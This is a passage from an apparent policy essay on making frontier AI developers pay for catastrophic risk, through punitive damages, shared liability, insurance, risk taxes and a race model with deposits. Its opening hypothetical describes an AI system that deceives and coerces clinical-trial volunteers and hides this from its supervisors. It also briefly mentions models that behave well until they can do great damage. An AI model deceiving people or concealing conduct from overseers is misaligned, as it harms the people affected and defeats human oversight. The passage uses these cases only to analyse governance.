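Weil's punitive damages would do this by charging for the catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals the danger. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss was:

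0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil's general formula for one victim's share is:

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm that no company could pay for, here $2 billion. Cₚ is the victim's compensation and Cₜ is the total for all victims, so the first ratio is 1 in 100. The second ratio measures how closely this victim's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, relative to the average for all the injuries. It is high if preventing such injuries would also do a lot to prevent a catastrophe. This ratio is meant to stop developers from escaping the charge by preventing embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. In this example all the injuries are alike, so the ratio is 1.

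In the example, the developer would have expected to pay the full $2 billion in punitive damages only if the smaller accident was almost certain to happen. If the accident had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to bring the expected payment back to $2 billion. So whether the scheme works depends on how many near misses come before each catastrophe. Weil gives two cases, 1,000 near misses and 10. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the award in each near miss would have to be $1 billion in the first case, which a large developer could pay, and $100 billion in the second, which might bankrupt it. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, extinction would cost about $80 quadrillion, and each award would have to be $80 trillion even with 1,000 near misses.

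Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare, and suggests that the government might then have to approve models before release, as it does with drugs. The kind of model that safety researchers fear most, one that behaves well until it can do great damage, would produce few near misses.

The proposal looks more useful for incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Delangue didn't think a lawsuit against OpenAI was worth the cost, but the prospect of a large punitive award might have changed his mind. The jury would have had to estimate how likely the same testing decisions were to lead to a catastrophe. If it estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, OpenAI would owe $1 billion. If it saw the breach as an ordinary setup error, OpenAI might owe almost nothing. Weil replies that regulators must make the same kind of estimate when they decide how strict to be, and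 they make it before anyone has seen how the system fails.

To adopt the plan, American courts would have to depart from precedent by awarding punitive damages when a developer had not acted with malice or recklessness, and by basing those damages on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks state courts have the power to do this, but he prefers legislation because developers could then learn the rules before the first accident.

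### Making rivals cover the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Suppose the damage is $500 billion and the developer responsible can pay $150 billion. Its rivals would owe $350 billion between them, and a rival judged twice as risky as another would owe twice as much. In the nuclear pool, by contrast, every operator pays the same amount per reactor.

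The company at fault would normally pay everything it had first, so sharing the remaining damages among its rivals wouldn't make it any less careful. Its rivals would gain a reason to watch it, because its accident could cost them billions. They might agree on outside audits, or give away tools for controlling AI that they would otherwise keep. Large American law firms compete for clients but already insure one another through mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law so that developers could cooperate without fear of prosecution.

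Measuring risk is a weak point. Friedman suggests a formula using computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These mostly measure how big a company is, and a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same amount. A better formula would need inspections and tests that regulators don't yet have.

The plan also depends on the underlying liability law. If victims can't prove negligence against the first company, its rivals owe nothing. Shared liability would raise the limit on what victims could collect, perhaps several times over, but the damage from a large enough disaster would still exceed what the industry could pay. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about ten times Anthropic's market value, and Friedman expects that AI could help someone release a worse virus.

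### What insurers can carry

Insurance can make a company more careful, because the insurer inspects it and charges more for carelessness. It can also make the company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which effect is stronger.

He concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm when it covers catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Competition already pushes companies to fix faults that annoy their customers, so insurers can do less to prevent those. Executives also tend to underestimate disasters they have never seen. Studies of pollution support this conclusion, since insurance has sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse but seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

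The kind of insurer matters too. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. By contrast, the federal fund for oil spills charges companies a flat rate per barrel, however careful they are. Trout therefore wants a law requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it owns, because the developer would still bear the risk.

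Private insurance is small compared with the possible losses. Trout finds that even the most heavily insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover. A million deaths, officially valued at $10 trillion, would cost 500 times that amount. Trout and colleagues estimate that private markets could bear an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. They consider the collapse of critical infrastructure, systemic economic disruption, and biological or nuclear attacks too large for private insurers, and say that no institution can insure against extinction.

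Trout was surprised to conclude that insurance would do little about the judgment-proof problem at the largest companies. Google or Microsoft could pay $20 billion without going bankrupt. Anthropic might not have been able to in 2025, but it now has several times that amount in reserve. Insurance of this size would therefore add little to what victims could collect from such companies, and its main value would be the insurer's inspections. Neither the companies nor their insurers could cover a loss of trillions.

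Insurers are meanwhile reducing the AI risk they carry. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policies for American insurers, has offered standard wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and other insurers have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Nearly all policies already exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, but these pay at most $50 million.

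Exclusions can be sensible because three developers account for more than 80% of businesses' use of frontier models, and one fault could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers have priced known dangers such as nuclear accidents reasonably well, even with little data. They did badly with terrorism before September 11, 2001, and with pandemic business closures, because they hadn't seriously considered them. Insurers can at least no longer overlook AI catastrophe.

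Trout and colleagues think insurers could provide cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Trout, the lead author of both papers, works for an AI insurance company, which would gain from a larger market. His 2026 co-authors include Weil and people from other insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse every claim. Experts in this field disagree about punitive damages, which is important for Weil's plan. Limiting these damages would make AI developers easier to insure, but Weil wants both larger punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

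Beyond private insurance, the paper considers government backing and catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a defined disaster happens and earn extra interest if it doesn't. The extra interest would be a market price for the risk of AI disasters, which revenue and share prices don't provide. But outsiders know much less than developers about the danger, so the price might be inaccurate. It would also leave out the risk of extinction, as share prices do.

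### A charge on added risk

A tax can be collected before an accident happens. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue for taxing AI to discourage harm, spread the gains and costs more evenly, and pay for oversight. Tax offices already have systems to collect and audit, and Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while many other laws need a larger majority in the Senate.

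Lawmakers have mostly targeted things that are easy to measure. Virginia has approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Taxes like these could raise money for safety research, but a careful company would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size. Weil makes a similar point by comparing AI with carbon dioxide. A tax per ton works well for carbon dioxide because every ton does about the same damage wherever it comes from, but two training runs of the same size may carry very different dangers.

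A tax on the danger itself would be:

charge = added probability of catastrophe × loss

If extinction is counted as a loss of $80 quadrillion, the charge for a new model that adds a 1 in 100 million chance of it is $800 million. That is about 1% of Anthropic's sales, which run at about $68 billion a year. If the model adds a 1 in 1 million chance, the charge is $80 billion, which is more than a year of those sales. Nobody can test a model well enough to tell the two probabilities apart.

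A government that thought the two probabilities equally likely could average its estimates and charge $40.4 billion. That is the correct expected cost given what the government knows, but if the lower probability is true, the developer pays about 50 times too much. Many experts give probabilities high enough to make averaging unnecessary, since a model that added a 1% chance of extinction would owe $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. A charge on extinction risk therefore works as a price only when the risk is below about 1 in a million, and amounts to a ban when the risk is higher.

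Developers would also dispute what counts as "added" risk. If Anthropic is right that its presence at the frontier lowers the total risk, it would owe nothing and might deserve a subsidy. Its competitors could make the same claim, and the tax office would have to decide which claims to accept.

Trout suggests that governments charge developers risk-based premiums for disasters that private insurers won't cover. He accepts that a premium for extinction is a tax, which could fund safety work.

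### The suicide region

Even a developer that feared for its own survival might need a charge to stop it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy AGI. The winner gets a prize worth V after spending I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and otherwise each country loses D, whichever of them deployed it. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

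winner: πV − (1 − π)D − I

loser: −(1 − π)D

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Suppose the investment is $9 billion, each country would lose $900 billion in a disaster, and the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe. The model then gives three thresholds:

| Smallest prize at which... | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
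| a country would rather deploy than let its rival do so | I / π | $10 billion |
| deploying first has a positive expected payoff | (I + (1 − π)D) / π | $110 billion |
| the two countries together expect to gain | (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π | $210 billion |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the suicide region. If the prize is $50 billion, a country that deploys first expects to lose $54 billion. It still deploys because it expects to lose $90 billion if its rival deploys first. Doubling the cost of the disaster leaves the first threshold at $10 billion and raises the second to $210 billion, so the region widens and the race continues.

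This gets worse when a competitor believes it is the safer one. If a country thinks its own AGI is 90% safe and its rival's only 80%, going first reduces its expected damage by $90 billion, so it would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing. Anthropic's reason for staying at the frontier is similar, though it also hopes to make its rivals safer.

Tan's main remedy is a private liability that falls only on whoever deploys unsafe AGI, so that it no longer cancels out. To bring the countries' decisions into line with their joint interest, the liability must be at least:

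2D

This comes to $1.8 trillion in the example, the combined loss of the two countries. Harm to the rest of the world would raise it. Tan concedes that nobody could put up the full amount for a global disaster, but a smaller liability would still narrow the suicide region.

A country would have to hand over the money before deployment, and an independent party would hold it. If the country deployed without a safety certificate, it would forfeit the deposit, whether or not anything went wrong. This rule avoids the problem of collecting a penalty after extinction, and it also implies a smaller deposit than Tan's formula. The figure of 2D assumes that the country pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10% chance in the example. If the country were certain to lose the deposit for skipping certification, $180 billion would have the same effect as a 10% chance of losing $1.8 trillion.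 The authority would still have to know that the risk is 10%, or at least trust the certificate.

The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, if the loser were guaranteed about 48% of it, neither country would deploy until their combined expected gain was positive. Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race by itself, because the winner would still take everything. Weil's punitive damages would at least attach a cost to such a disaster.

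The result depends on assuming that if one country waits, the other will deploy at once and be no safer. If waiting gave both countries time to improve safety, the disaster would no longer cancel out. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, whereas AI companies today share the market and follow one another within months. The model describes a final race for military dominance better than it describes the competition to sell chatbots.

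### Rivals abroad, small firms and unpriced benefits

Charging developers in one country could push development to another. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to wherever taxes are lowest. A country could respond by charging for models sold to its citizens, wherever the developer trained them, and by holding foreign developers liable for harm they cause within its borders. Weil admits that liability judgments are hard to enforce against a company with no assets in the country. He proposes treaties under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce one another's judgments, but doubts they are achievable. Liability would do even less to deter a government that built the technology itself.

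Courts also cannot deal with every way a developer adds to the danger. If a company publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, and the leading developer then rushes out something dangerous, nobody could plausibly sue the first company. A charge on training could cover that company's contribution to the danger, if the government could estimate how much it had sped up the race.

Large companies might also welcome charges that their smaller rivals can't afford. A requirement to have $20 billion available would hardly affect Google, but it could close a start-up. Applying the rule only to models with dangerous capabilities, as Weil's insurance requirement would, partly addresses this by exempting, for example, a start-up that makes software for dentists. Start-ups building frontier models would still need cover, because exempting them for being poor would bring back the judgment-proof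 problem. A mutual could help smaller developers buy cover, as long as its largest members didn't set the rules to keep them out. Even so, some safe and useful start-ups would probably fail.

The best economic objection is that developers aren't paid for all of AI's benefits either. If they keep only a small part of the good they do, charging them for all the harm could leave the world with too little AI. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly instead of letting developers ignore the risks. Suppose two models each bring outsiders $10 billion of benefits, but one causes $1 billion of expected harm and the other $20 billion. A government that does nothing treats both developers the same, while one that subsidises the benefits and charges for the expected harm leaves the first developer $9 billion better off and the second $10 billion worse off.

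That is the right principle, though governments are likely to misjudge both the subsidy and the charge. If they could set neither accurately, a modest charge might be worse than none for a model that speeds up medicine and adds little danger. For a model with a serious chance of causing extinction, the unpriced benefits would have to be enormous for no charge to be the better choice.

Other critics prefer conventional regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, the three policy researchers Weil was answering, want liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators are ready. They worry that reckless developers will ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Weil responds by proposing compulsory insurance, which would let a more cautious company refuse to cover a model. A developer couldn't deploy the model unless an insurer covered it or the developer's investors put up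 the money. Because no insurer will cover the worst risks, the requirement would in practice ban models that pose them.

### Whether payment makes the risk permissible

Suppose a government managed to set the right charge, and a developer paid a charge of $80 billion for a model that adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If the developer still made a profit, the model's gains would exceed the expected loss, so building it would be efficient in the Kaldor–Hicks sense.

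The charge comes to $10 for each person alive. If the US Treasury keeps it, a farmer in Nigeria bears the same risk as an American and gets nothing. If the farmer receives the $10, he is paid for the risk at the American value of a life, but nobody has asked him whether he accepts. A factory owner who damages a neighbour's roof can put things right by paying for the repair, but leaving $10 on every doorstep does not make up for then doing something that might kill the whole town.

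Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes may be a poor remedy for harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Few people would let an employer discriminate in return for a tax, even if the employer's profits exceeded the harm. A risk of death differs because people can't live ordinary lives without imposing some on others. A charge could help make a very small risk acceptable if the money gave everyone a fair share of the benefits, as Hansson's standard requires. Drivers pay for insurance and road taxes under such a system, but those payments don't entitle them to drive drunk. A developer that had paid in full for a 5% chance of killing everyone would still need permission from the people it endangered, or from institutions authorized to give it for them.
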